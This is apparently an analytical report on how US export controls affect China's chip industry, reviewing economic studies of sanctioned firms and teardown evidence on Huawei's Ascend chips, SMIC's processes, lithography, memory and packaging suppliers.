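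Scale matters a great deal in chipmaking because companies spend billions before the first sale and yields improve with practice. ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank, therefore argued that the controls would give Chinese chipmakers the scale to cut prices and invest in the next generation of chips, while American firms would have less to spend on research.

The second step fails if the local product is too poor to use, and the third fails if the supplier can't make more of it. When the supplier can't make more, new customers mostly push up the price, so the supplier earns money for research but doesn't get the practice that comes from producing more.

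### A ban as a loss of inputs

The second theory starts with producers who depend on foreign goods. Without the best machines or parts, they use worse substitutes or slower methods, such as SMIC's repeated exposures with older lithography machines. Their costs rise and their products get worse, so they sell less and have less to spend on research. They also lose contact with foreign suppliers they used to learn from.

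A hypothetical example shows how a ban on chipmaking tools and a ban on chips can offset each other. Suppose a factory's unit cost falls by 20% each time its total past output doubles, and a ban on tools then raises that cost by 50%. The factory would need about 3.5 times its earlier total output to get back to its old cost. A ban on Nvidia's chips could create enough orders for that, but only if the factory has enough machines to fill them.

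### Why chip controls and tool controls differ

An export ban on a foreign product protects the Chinese firms that compete with it and hurts those that use it as an input.

| Foreign product | Chinese firms that compete with it | Chinese firms that need it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Huawei, Cambricon | Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC | Huawei and other chip designers |
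| Chipmaking tools | Naura, AMEC | SMIC, CXMT |

The ban on AI chips helps Huawei. The ban on memory hurts it directly, and the ban on chipmaking tools hurts it indirectly by restricting SMIC, which makes its processors, so theory alone can't predict the net effect.

Some statistical evidence supports this asymmetry. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) reports that Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) found that American sanctions on upstream sectors reduced Chinese firms' innovation, productivity and profits, while sanctions on downstream sectors increased them. Han, Jiang and Mei used patent citations to decide which sectors were upstream, so their categories only roughly match the rows above. But tools are upstream of chips on any sensible definition, so this evidence suggests that the tool controls are the ones more likely to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

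Chinese toolmakers have gained from the protection. CSIS reports that they had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. CSIS thinks the gains probably come from equipment for older process nodes, which helps Huawei's AI chips little for now. They may help later if the same firms learn to make better machines, so a tool ban could hurt SMIC for years and then leave it with local suppliers it would not otherwise have had.

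The chip ban hurts Chinese AI developers most, and some of their research went into needing fewer chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese researchers shifted towards compression, ways of adapting models that need less computation, and other means of saving computing power. They also counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of shared code to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, against 0.012 for American-linked ones. This is an association, and Chinese developers had other reasons to be busy in those years. But scarcity can lead researchers to look for ways to do without a product as well as ways to make it.

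### The argument for keeping China dependent

Some opponents of the controls use the protection theory to argue that the United States should sell China chips that are good enough to keep buyers away from Huawei, but not Nvidia's best. The argument holds only if Chinese companies buy the chips, the purchases replace Huawei's sales, the lost sales slow Huawei down, and that setback matters more than the computing power China gains.

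History before 2022 supports the first two. Chinese companies resisted decades of official pressure to buy local chips while better foreign ones were on sale. But those companies were free to choose, and Beijing has since restricted their choice by discouraging purchases of the H20 and then holding most of the H200s at the border. American companies can't keep China dependent on their chips if its government refuses them.

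The second premise also depends on Huawei having chips left to sell. If Huawei and SMIC sell everything they can make, an extra Nvidia chip in China adds to the total supply without replacing a Huawei chip. Reuters' sources described such a shortage in late 2026. Nvidia's chips might still lower Huawei's prices, and therefore its research budget, but that is a weaker effect than taking its customers.

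Chinese firms don't gain all the sales that American firms lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), an ITIF study, modelled a hypothetical complete break in the semiconductor trade between the United States and China. In the model's first year, American firms lost about $77 billion of sales, while mainland Chinese firms gained only $9 billion, South Korean firms $21 billion, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms $12–15 billion each. The model covers every kind of chip. In AI chips, where American rules also bind foreign manufacturers, the Chinese share of the gains would probably be much larger.

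On the third premise, Nvidia legally sold weakened chips in China for most of the time between October 2022 and April 2025, and Huawei still released the Ascend 910B and 910C in those years. Huawei might have moved faster without competition from Nvidia, but the sales did not stop it. The policy becomes harder to run as Ascend chips improve, because Nvidia has to sell better chips to draw buyers away from Huawei. A chip good enough to do that in 2026 also helps Chinese AI companies considerably, which puts the fourth premise in doubt.

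Supporters of strict controls accept some of this reasoning but reach the opposite policy conclusion. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to the economist Marco Macchiavelli, concedes that controls cost American companies sales. It argues that relative position matters more, and that the greater danger is foreign competitors selling China what American firms can't. On that view, the worst arrangement is a market closed to American firms but open to their foreign competitors. The dependence argument was probably strongest in 2022, before Chinese buyers had seen how quickly Washington could cut them off.

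### What happened to Chinese firms that lost suppliers

Most of the statistical studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much affected firms changed after a control took effect, then subtract the change at similar unaffected firms. If research spending rises 60% in the first group and 20% in the second, they attribute the 40-point gap to the control. The method works only if both groups would have changed equally without the control.

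The best evidence on supply links comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed staff report revised in 2025. It matches three American control lists, including the Entity List, to a database of who supplies whom, with data up to the third quarter of 2023, and compares listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones for three years before and after listing. The listed companies lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing non-American suppliers also earned more afterwards, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. The report cites the Dutch lithography maker ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese chipmakers until the Netherlands restricted its exports too.

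American suppliers became cautious about China in general. After one of their customers was added to an export control list, they ended 50–75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable suppliers did, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. Unlisted Chinese companies therefore had good reason to look for local suppliers, which fits the fear that Shivakumar and his co-authors describe. The sellers who told cloud providers in 2026 to drop all their Chinese customers showed the same caution.

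These results support the first two steps of the protection theory. They don't test the third, because a count of suppliers gives a Chinese lithography firm the same weight as ASML. Investors, at least, expected Chinese suppliers to profit. In a paper they label very preliminary, Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that share prices of listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose by more than the market in the days around each announcement, while those of American suppliers fell. The Chinese suppliers' profits later rose too.

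The most careful study of research spending, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier control. In June 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 of them after consultation. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods from the dropped categories, over the period from 2000 to 2013.

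The affected firms' imports of restricted goods fell in value by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries together, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Private firms accounted for most of the response. When each firm was matched to a more similar comparison firm, the patent effects remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

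The study found that patent applications in related technologies rose by 361% among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods. The increase was only 0.07 applications per supplier a year, from an implied base of about 0.02, so a group of 100 suppliers would have gone from roughly two related applications a year to nine. The study also identified suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of these firms may have become suppliers because of it. An increase is believable, but the 361% figure is weak evidence of how much the suppliers could make.

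Although the affected firms did more research, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. A newer study, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), found far larger losses among firms on the Entity List. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. They followed 149 listed Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024 and compared them with firms in the same industries that were not yet on the list or never joined it. Listing cut revenue by 58% on average, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the firms shrank but mostly didn't come close to failing.

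An export control limits what a firm can buy, so it is a little surprising that it would also cut the firm's sales by more than half. Albertson and colleagues suggest that listed firms may make worse products without American parts, seem risky to customers, or be unable to make enough to fill their orders. The firms also kept more workers per unit of sales than before, as a company would if it expected the losses to be temporary. The average revenue loss was 35% in the first year after listing and 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

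Other researchers found that firms on the Entity List file more patents and spend more on research, as Albertson and his co-authors acknowledge. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a company that loses access to an essential part has to pay engineers to replace it while its own revenue is shrinking. Its Chinese suppliers, meanwhile, gain a customer. The controls therefore appear to backfire when judged by patents and to work when judged by revenue, in some cases at the same firms.

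Huawei is hard for either side to explain because it is both a sanctioned buyer and a protected seller. The average firm in the MITRE sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan and 637 employees before listing, so the study provides little evidence about a company with Huawei's size and state backing.

Patents show some losses on the Chinese side too. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields that American restrictions covered with fields they did not. American applications for patents in China fell by 12–40% in the restricted fields. Chinese companies also filed less abroad. A possible explanation in the paper is that their American market was shrinking, which weakened their incentive to invent for it. If so, the tensions reduced Chinese firms' market in America while protecting their market at home.

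### What the controls did to American firms

Under the protection theory, Nvidia and its peers also lose revenue and so do less research. Crosignani and colleagues found that share prices of American suppliers fell by 2.5% relative to the market in the 20 days after a customer's listing, a loss of $857 million for the average firm and about $130 billion in all. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, but their investment in equipment and buildings did not change significantly. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites these figures as a sign that the crackdown is "boomeranging". That fairly describes the American losses, but the figures can't show whether Chinese firms caught up.

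Research spending in the chip industry did not fall. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 American and allied companies in a leading chip share index and identifies those affected by the controls from their own statements to investors. In the two years after October 2022, affected companies raised research spending by 68% over the previous two years, and the others by 27%. After the US put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, both groups had raised it by about 30%. The 68% figure is not good evidence that controls help research, because the affected companies sell AI chips or the means to make them and were benefiting from the AI boom, as the study's author, Andreas Schumacher, points out. It does show that the lost Chinese sales had not left them short of money for research by late 2024.

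Could the United States even gain from holding Chinese chipmakers back? Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, answer with a standard model of trade in which each country makes the goods it is relatively best at. If Washington makes foreign producers slightly less efficient, Americans keep importing the same goods and pay more for them. If it makes them so inefficient that production moves to the United States, American wages rise relative to foreign ones, which may outweigh the higher cost of making the goods at home. In the simplest version, Americans gain when

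ln(American unit cost ÷ foreign unit cost) < 1 ÷ [(1 + θ)(1 − m)]

Here m is the share of imports in American spending, and θ measures how strongly trade responds to costs. At the paper's import share of 7.7%, the American producer can be up to 43% more expensive if θ is 2, but only 24% if θ is 4. In the paper's fuller model of semiconductors, partial sabotage lowers American incomes, but comprehensive sabotage can raise them.

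The result gives some support to the view that half-measures are the worst choice. But the model leaves out retaliation and learning, and it measures American incomes, not Chinese capacity. The gain also comes from bringing production home, but the United States was not importing its AI accelerators from Chinese chipmakers.

### Older embargoes

The obvious precedent is the Cold War, when the Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its rules covered transistors from the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union built its own chip industry and copied IBM's computers from the late 1960s, but it stayed years behind the West. An embargoed country can therefore build a complete domestic supply chain that is still uncompetitive.

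It is doubtful how far this applies to China. Soviet chipmakers worked for planners and the military and had almost no consumer market to learn from. Chinese chipmakers supply the world's largest electronics industry, and CSIS estimates that China has about half of global capacity for older kinds of chips. But making a leading chip in 2026 requires far more specialised machines than it did in 1970, and no country makes all of them.

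Supporters of the protection theory often point to the Napoleonic Wars. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite work by Réka Juhász showing that the blockade of trade with Britain led French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on French industry. The blockade kept out British yarn, but French workshops could build the spinning machines themselves. It is therefore a good parallel for the ban on Nvidia's chips, which are also a finished product, but not for the ban on lithography tools, which are used to make chips.

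When China cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010, foreign industries that used a lot of them innovated and exported more, according to research by Alfaro and colleagues that Albertson and colleagues describe. That result may not carry over to chip controls. Other countries can mine and refine rare earths, and the added cost is small relative to the price of a finished motor or magnet, whereas extreme ultraviolet lithography has a single supplier.

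### Where the evidence is weak

Chinese subsidies arrived at the same time as the controls and often went to the same companies. For example, the second round of the national chip fund came five months after the US put Huawei on the Entity List. A study that compares sanctioned firms with others therefore measures the combined effect of sanctions and subsidies. That combined effect can be attributed to the sanctions only if Beijing gave the subsidies because of them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) found that China's chip subsidies are not exceptional for the size of its market. That makes it harder to attribute China's progress to unusually large subsidies, but the overlap in timing still makes the two effects hard to separate.

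Washington also lists firms that are already strong in strategic technologies, and these might have filed more patents anyway. Albertson and colleagues could use only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese organisations because the rest lacked enough financial data. Firms that closed or stopped reporting soon after listing are missing, so the true losses may be larger than the estimates. The 2007 study largely avoids the selection problem, since both of its groups imported goods that American officials had considered restricting. But its data end in 2013, and it does not establish whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity.

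Patents are a poor measure of progress in chipmaking, because a firm can patent a better etching method and still be unable to build a machine that runs reliably in a factory. None of these studies measures yield, output or performance.

Simple before-and-after comparisons are worse than any of these. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the rules came out on 7 October, so more than three-quarters of that year's output came before them.

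The biggest problem with these studies is that they barely cover the main policy in dispute, the limits on Nvidia's chips. The supply-link study ends a year after the October 2022 rules, and the MITRE study leaves out firms with less than three years of data after listing. Economists have therefore mostly measured the effects of blacklisting particular companies, or of restricting particular goods in 2007. The limits on Nvidia's chips applied to all of China at once, so no group of Chinese AI companies kept free access and could serve as a comparison. There is also no closely comparable company for Huawei, which by October 2022 had been on the Entity List for more than three years.

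## Teardowns and supplier evidence: how domestic and integrated the chain is

Engineers can find out who made the parts inside a Huawei chip by buying one and taking it apart, a process called a teardown. Patents and revenue figures don't contain this information. The engineers open the package, photograph the dies and read any markings, which on memory can include the maker and the week of packaging. Then they slice through the processor and measure the spacing of its transistors and wires under an electron microscope. Each foundry's process has its own combination of dimensions, so the measurements usually identify the foundry. The most thorough analyses also document the full set of masks, the stencils through which the foundry prints each layer. One example is *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* by TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that specialises in teardowns.

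A teardown is very good evidence about the chip examined but weaker evidence about a whole product line, because a maker can use different suppliers in different batches. It also can't identify the brand of machine used to make the chip. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) sliced up a Huawei phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning but not what kind of light the foundry had used. A chip with only Chinese parts can still depend on Dutch and Japanese machines, and the evidence for that has to come from trade data, company reports and journalists.

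### Foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip that year. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found processor dies made by TSMC and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TechInsights found foreign parts in multiple samples, but Bloomberg wrote only that Huawei had used them in "at least some" of its leading chips.

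SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. The samples were not random, and SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so the exact share of Ascends with TSMC dies is unknown. But if half of all Ascends had contained SMIC dies, it would be surprising for none of the samples to have them.

After TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, Huawei ordered about $500 million of its 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of American export rules. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report, that this brought Huawei more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. CSIS's sources put the figure at over 2 million, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Each 910C needs two dies, so on these estimates the stock was enough for between 1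 million and 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, most of them in the last months of 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million between 2 December, when the US announced its limits, and the compliance deadline at the end of that month. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI gives the same total, though the two estimates may not be independent.

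The memory had a different legal status from the wafers. Selling HBM to an ordinary Chinese company was legal until the new rule took effect, but passing it on to Huawei, which was already under sanctions, was more doubtful legally. After that, direct sales required a licence. SemiAnalysis alleges that distributors then shipped HBM attached to chips that did not work, presumably because the rule covered memory sold as a separate component. Patel and colleagues believe this route closed in 2025 after they exposed it. Epoch AI still assumes some smuggling, but it treats any unusual jump in two distributors' revenue as illegal memory sales and calls the result "highly speculative".

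The 910C was therefore a Chinese design built largely from foreign parts, which complicates the claim that sanctions pushed Huawei to build a domestic chain. Huawei moved work to SMIC after 2020 but went back to TSMC as soon as it found a way in, a risk it would not have needed to take if it had a good domestic supplier. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

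Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) during 2026. Its estimates imply that about a third of that year's Ascend chips contain foreign HBM, half use a slower kind of memory that a Chinese firm can supply, and only about 16% use Chinese HBM. These shares come from a model of Huawei's likely supplies, not from teardowns.

### The links and their suppliers

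In the table, "domestic" means Chinese firms do the work without depending heavily on foreign inputs. "Partly domestic" means Chinese firms do it with important foreign machines, parts or materials. "Foreign" means Chinese products are hardly used yet to make advanced chips.

| Link | Status | Chinese suppliers | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Domestic | HiSilicon, Cambricon, T-Head | Little |
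| Design software | Partly domestic | Huawei, SMIC and universities | Synopsys and Cadence have fuller toolsets |
| Processor manufacturing | Partly domestic | SMIC, with Hua Hong to follow | Machines and materials; TSMC dies in older Ascends |
| Lithography machines | Foreign | Aishengna, SMEE | ASML and Nikon |
| Etching, deposition and polishing tools | Partly domestic | Naura, AMEC, Hwatsing | American and Japanese tools |
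| Light-sensitive coatings and the machines that apply them | Foreign | Nata, Xuzhou B&C, Kingsemi | Japanese suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Partly domestic | CXMT, XMC | Samsung and SK Hynix stacks; foreign tools |
| Packaging | Partly domestic | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Dutch, Austrian and Japanese tools |

If a domestic chain only requires Chinese firms to carry out the steps, an Ascend 950 with an SMIC processor and CXMT memory qualifies, but the 910C in the teardowns does not. The table uses a stricter test because foreign machines need spare parts and servicing, so a supplier's government can still interrupt production years after the sale.

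### Design and design software

Before the sanctions, HiSilicon was one of TSMC's largest customers and the only customer for TSMC's first process to use EUV lithography. It kept its design skills after losing access to the foundry. Cambricon also designs its own processors. According to Global Times, the company says it builds its chips and software around its own instruction set, the basic list of commands a processor understands.

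Chip designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA), software that arranges the transistors and checks that the circuit will work. The main suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American. The US restricted their tools for the most advanced chips in 2022, then imposed a much broader ban in 2025 and lifted it within two months as part of a deal over rare earths. Huawei still can't buy the tools because it remains on the American blacklist. But it has released several phone processors made by SMIC since 2023, so it must have workable software of its own.

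Design software may still limit what Huawei's designers can do. Foundries supply standard cells, small ready-made circuits that designers tile across a chip. TSMC's N6 process offers a compact set and a faster, larger set, and designers mix them. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set in Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, and attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's more constrained design tools. This evidence comes from one chip, and an engineer examining a few slices could miss a second set. The finding does fit their wider judgement that China has built a working design flow without replacing everything that Synopsys and Cadence sell.

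### SMIC's factories

SMIC has made Huawei's phone processors since 2023 on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. The successor, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from its dimensions and concluded that it remains "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV.

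SMIC reaches that density with DUV machines, and repeated exposure is only part of the method. For the transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, Ahmad and Wagner reconstruct a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart.
2. Another machine coats them with a thin film, and an etching tool removes the film everywhere except on the ridges' sides.
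3. A further etch removes the ridges, which leaves two thin lines for each one, 64 nanometres apart.
4. The factory repeats the coating and etching on those lines and gets a grid 32 nanometres apart.

The thickness of the film now sets the width of the lines, so small coating errors end up in the finished chip. The lowest layer of wiring in the Kirin 9030 has lines that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres wide, which is consistent with this technique. Much of the extra work falls on deposition and etching tools, which Chinese firms are better at making than lithography machines, but the factory still needs additional exposures and masks. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a published comparison in which a DUV-only 7 nm process needs about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second metal layer, against about 10 for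 a TSMC process with EUV.

Every added step can also introduce defects. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis figure of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre for SMIC's 7 nm production, around double TSMC's rate on N5 and N6. Under the simple yield formula, a 400-square-millimetre die like the Ascend 950's would have a yield of about 57% at SMIC's rate and about 76% at half that rate. The CSIS sources who described SMIC in early 2025 implied a worse rate of about 0.24, which would give a 38% yield. The difference between the two SMIC rates may reflect real improvement or different sources.

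Huawei makes the 950 on N+3, which is newer and harder to run than N+2. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expects it to "face significant yield challenges". The Kirin 9030 is already in shops, so SMIC can produce small N+3 dies, but at about 140 square millimetres the chip is too small to show whether SMIC can produce large ones cheaply.

SMIC has relied on foreign machines for all of this. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese chipmakers stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect, not to an indigenous breakthrough. That describes the lithography fairly but understates the work of SMIC's engineers, who achieved N6-class density with those machines.

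Huawei may also still use TSMC for chips that support its AI accelerators. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes the switches that link Ascends together, with shell companies placing the orders, and that it has made a Huawei server processor on a 5 nm process. They offer less evidence for this than for the Ascend dies. If they are right, the TSMC orders also help Huawei's domestic production by leaving more of SMIC's limited capacity for AI chips.

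### Lithography machines

Chinese toolmakers had 0.2% of the world lithography market in 2025, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chinese factories have instead installed foreign machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

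In July 2026, Reuters identified the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna as the producer of China's first domestic immersion DUV machines (Potkin, 2026). These machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to allow finer patterns, and factories need them for 7 nm chips. Aishengna reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

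Potkin's report that "mass production" had begun relied on one unnamed person, who added that the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Five machines a year is also a small number for mass production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares it with ASML's 130. Even if Aishengna meets its plan for both years, it will have supplied 25 machines, about a seventh of the number China imported during the previous four-year buying spree.

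The Chinese machines are also not equivalent to ASML's. Tom's Hardware compares the best Chinese DUV machine, made by Yuliangsheng, to a model that ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm chips. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025 and might integrate it into a 28 nm process by 2027. The AI Futures Project forecast in June 2026 that a commercially viable Chinese machine for 7 nm chips would arrive between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035. That forecast came a month before the news about Aishengna, which could justify an earlier date, but delivering a machine for testing is still far from running it profitably at 7 nm.

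China's new DUV lithography machines use mostly domestic components, but some critical ones are Japanese, according to trade reporting quoted in Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. The same reporting attributes limits on 2026 output to delays at local suppliers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older Chinese lithography firm, claims to source within China more than 90% of the key components for its chip-factory machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

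A count of components can mislead, because a lithography machine depends on a few parts that are extremely hard to make. The German company Zeiss has been ASML's sole supplier of projection lenses since 1983. Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent supply over 80% of the lasers for this type of DUV machine, while China's RSLaser has a prototype suited to 90 and 65 nm machines. SMEE could source 90% of its parts in China and still lack the lens and laser, which determine how fine a line its machines can print. In late 2023, one of SMEE's shareholders claimed that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then retracted the claim.

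TrendForce (2026), citing Reuters, reports that engineers in China completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and can generate EUV light, but it has not produced a working chip. Potkin describes it as years from production. Even Global Times quotes a Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, who names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

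Foreign influence over the machines already in China may matter more in the next few years. They need maintenance, and former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can service most of them but can't supply spare parts of American origin that fall under export controls. A bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 would ban servicing immersion machines in China. If it became law, the Aishengna machines would be worth having even if they were slow and imprecise.

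### Other tools and materials

China is much stronger in the tools that remove, add and polish material. Dohmen and Feldgoise put its 2025 world market share at 12.6% in polishing, 10.2% in etching and cleaning, and 9.8% in deposition, where its share rose by 2.4 percentage points in a year. These figures overstate how much Chinese equipment SMIC can use on N+3, because they include sales of tools for all chips, and most chips don't need the most advanced tools. Etching is the most likely exception, since AMEC says its etching tools work for 5 nm chips.

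Photoresist and the machines that apply it are a less visible weakness in China's supply chain. Before each lithography exposure, a machine called a coater track spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the wafer, and afterwards it develops the pattern. Tokyo Electron of Japan held 89% of the world market for these machines in 2022. Its Chinese rival Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is aiming for 14 nm. Four Japanese firms supply 72.5% of the photoresist for the relevant wavelength, and Chinese firms have less than 1% of the kind for immersion machines. The Chinese producer Nata passed its first customer's tests in 2020 but still had little volume by 2024. The chairman of another, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of China's core advanced resists to take five more years.

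An Aishengna machine in an SMIC factory would therefore probably work alongside a Japanese coater track and use Japanese photoresist. Japan could stop the work without ASML's involvement, and factories have to keep buying photoresist because they use it up.

### Memory

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, with 9.5% of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Making HBM also requires stacking DRAM dies, which is difficult. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concludes that no Chinese manufacturer could produce HBM in volume as of November.

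CXMT's best HBM is reportedly in an early production run, and several Chinese chip designers have samples. Only about 20–30% of the stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT needs two to three and a half times as many wafers for the same output. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it had produced any HBM.

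This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Epoch AI assumes four stacks per chip, which makes nearly a million stacks, about a thirteenth of the 2024 stockpile. A million stacks might still count as "not in volume" by Korean standards. Epoch AI based its estimate on another firm's estimates of CXMT's factory capacity, and Tom's Hardware reports that limited production of CXMT's newest HBM will come only by the end of 2026, so Epoch AI's figure looks more likely to be too high than too low.

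CXMT's factories also use foreign tools. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron, learned parts of the process from American and Japanese toolmakers, and stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it feared sanctions. It can still buy Japanese machines for making the vertical connections through a stack.

Huawei has tried to reduce its need for HBM. The Ascend 950 uses memory that Huawei calls its own, named HiBL in the 950PR and HiZQ in the faster 950DT. Many news reports describe both as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. The chip's bandwidth, half that of the 910C for the same capacity, also fits LPDDR. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities, so Huawei has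 probably accepted slower memory that it can get in China.

Huawei doesn't name the company that makes its memory, and Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei has no memory factory of its own. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, describes a newer design from the programme of an engineering conference due in 2027. Huawei joins a control chip to five whole wafers bonded together, instead of stacking separate dies. This allows a very wide connection, but it prevents the maker from discarding bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked and the faults were independent, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would be free of faults, before counting any bonding errors. The maker could recover some of the faulty stacks by building in spare circuits.

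Judging by its latest phones, Huawei still buys foreign memory when it can. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung chips in the Kirin 9030 Pro, and both Samsung and CXMT memory in the more expensive version. The CXMT part dated from November 2025. The HBM rule does not cover phone memory, and the Samsung chips were a current product, not leftovers of an old one. So CXMT's memory is good enough for Huawei to use but has not yet replaced Samsung's.

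### Packaging

Packaging should be the easiest part of the supply chain for China, apart from design. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work there for decades, which gave JCET, Tongfu and Huatian scale and experience. The memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers together for its storage chips, and Samsung licensed its patents for the technique in 2025. JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack HBM from CXMT's wafers, and CXMT is building its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion).

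Many of the best tools used by Chinese chip-packaging companies are foreign. For the most advanced method, hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder, Epoch AI lists Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria as key suppliers, with Japan's DISCO for cutting and thinning wafers. US export rules don't restrict most of these tools. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. This could mean that Chinese packaging is expanding quickly, that firms are stocking up in case of a ban, or both.

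Dohmen and Feldgoise found that Chinese toolmakers lost world market share in 2025 in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging equipment, while Chinese makers of factory tools gained. Export controls may explain part of the contrast. Buyers who could still order from Besi had less reason to try a Chinese alternative, although Naura did unveil a hybrid bonder in March 2026. The protection theory predicts this contrast, but one year of market shares can't rule out other causes.

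### What Huawei owns and what it buys

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis make the strongest case that the chain is vertically integrated, describing Huawei's operation as a "capable network of tools, fabs [chip factories], and design". They estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year. They also believe that Huawei owns and operates a group of new factories staffed by its own employees, and that it created the toolmaker SiCarrier to copy foreign machines.

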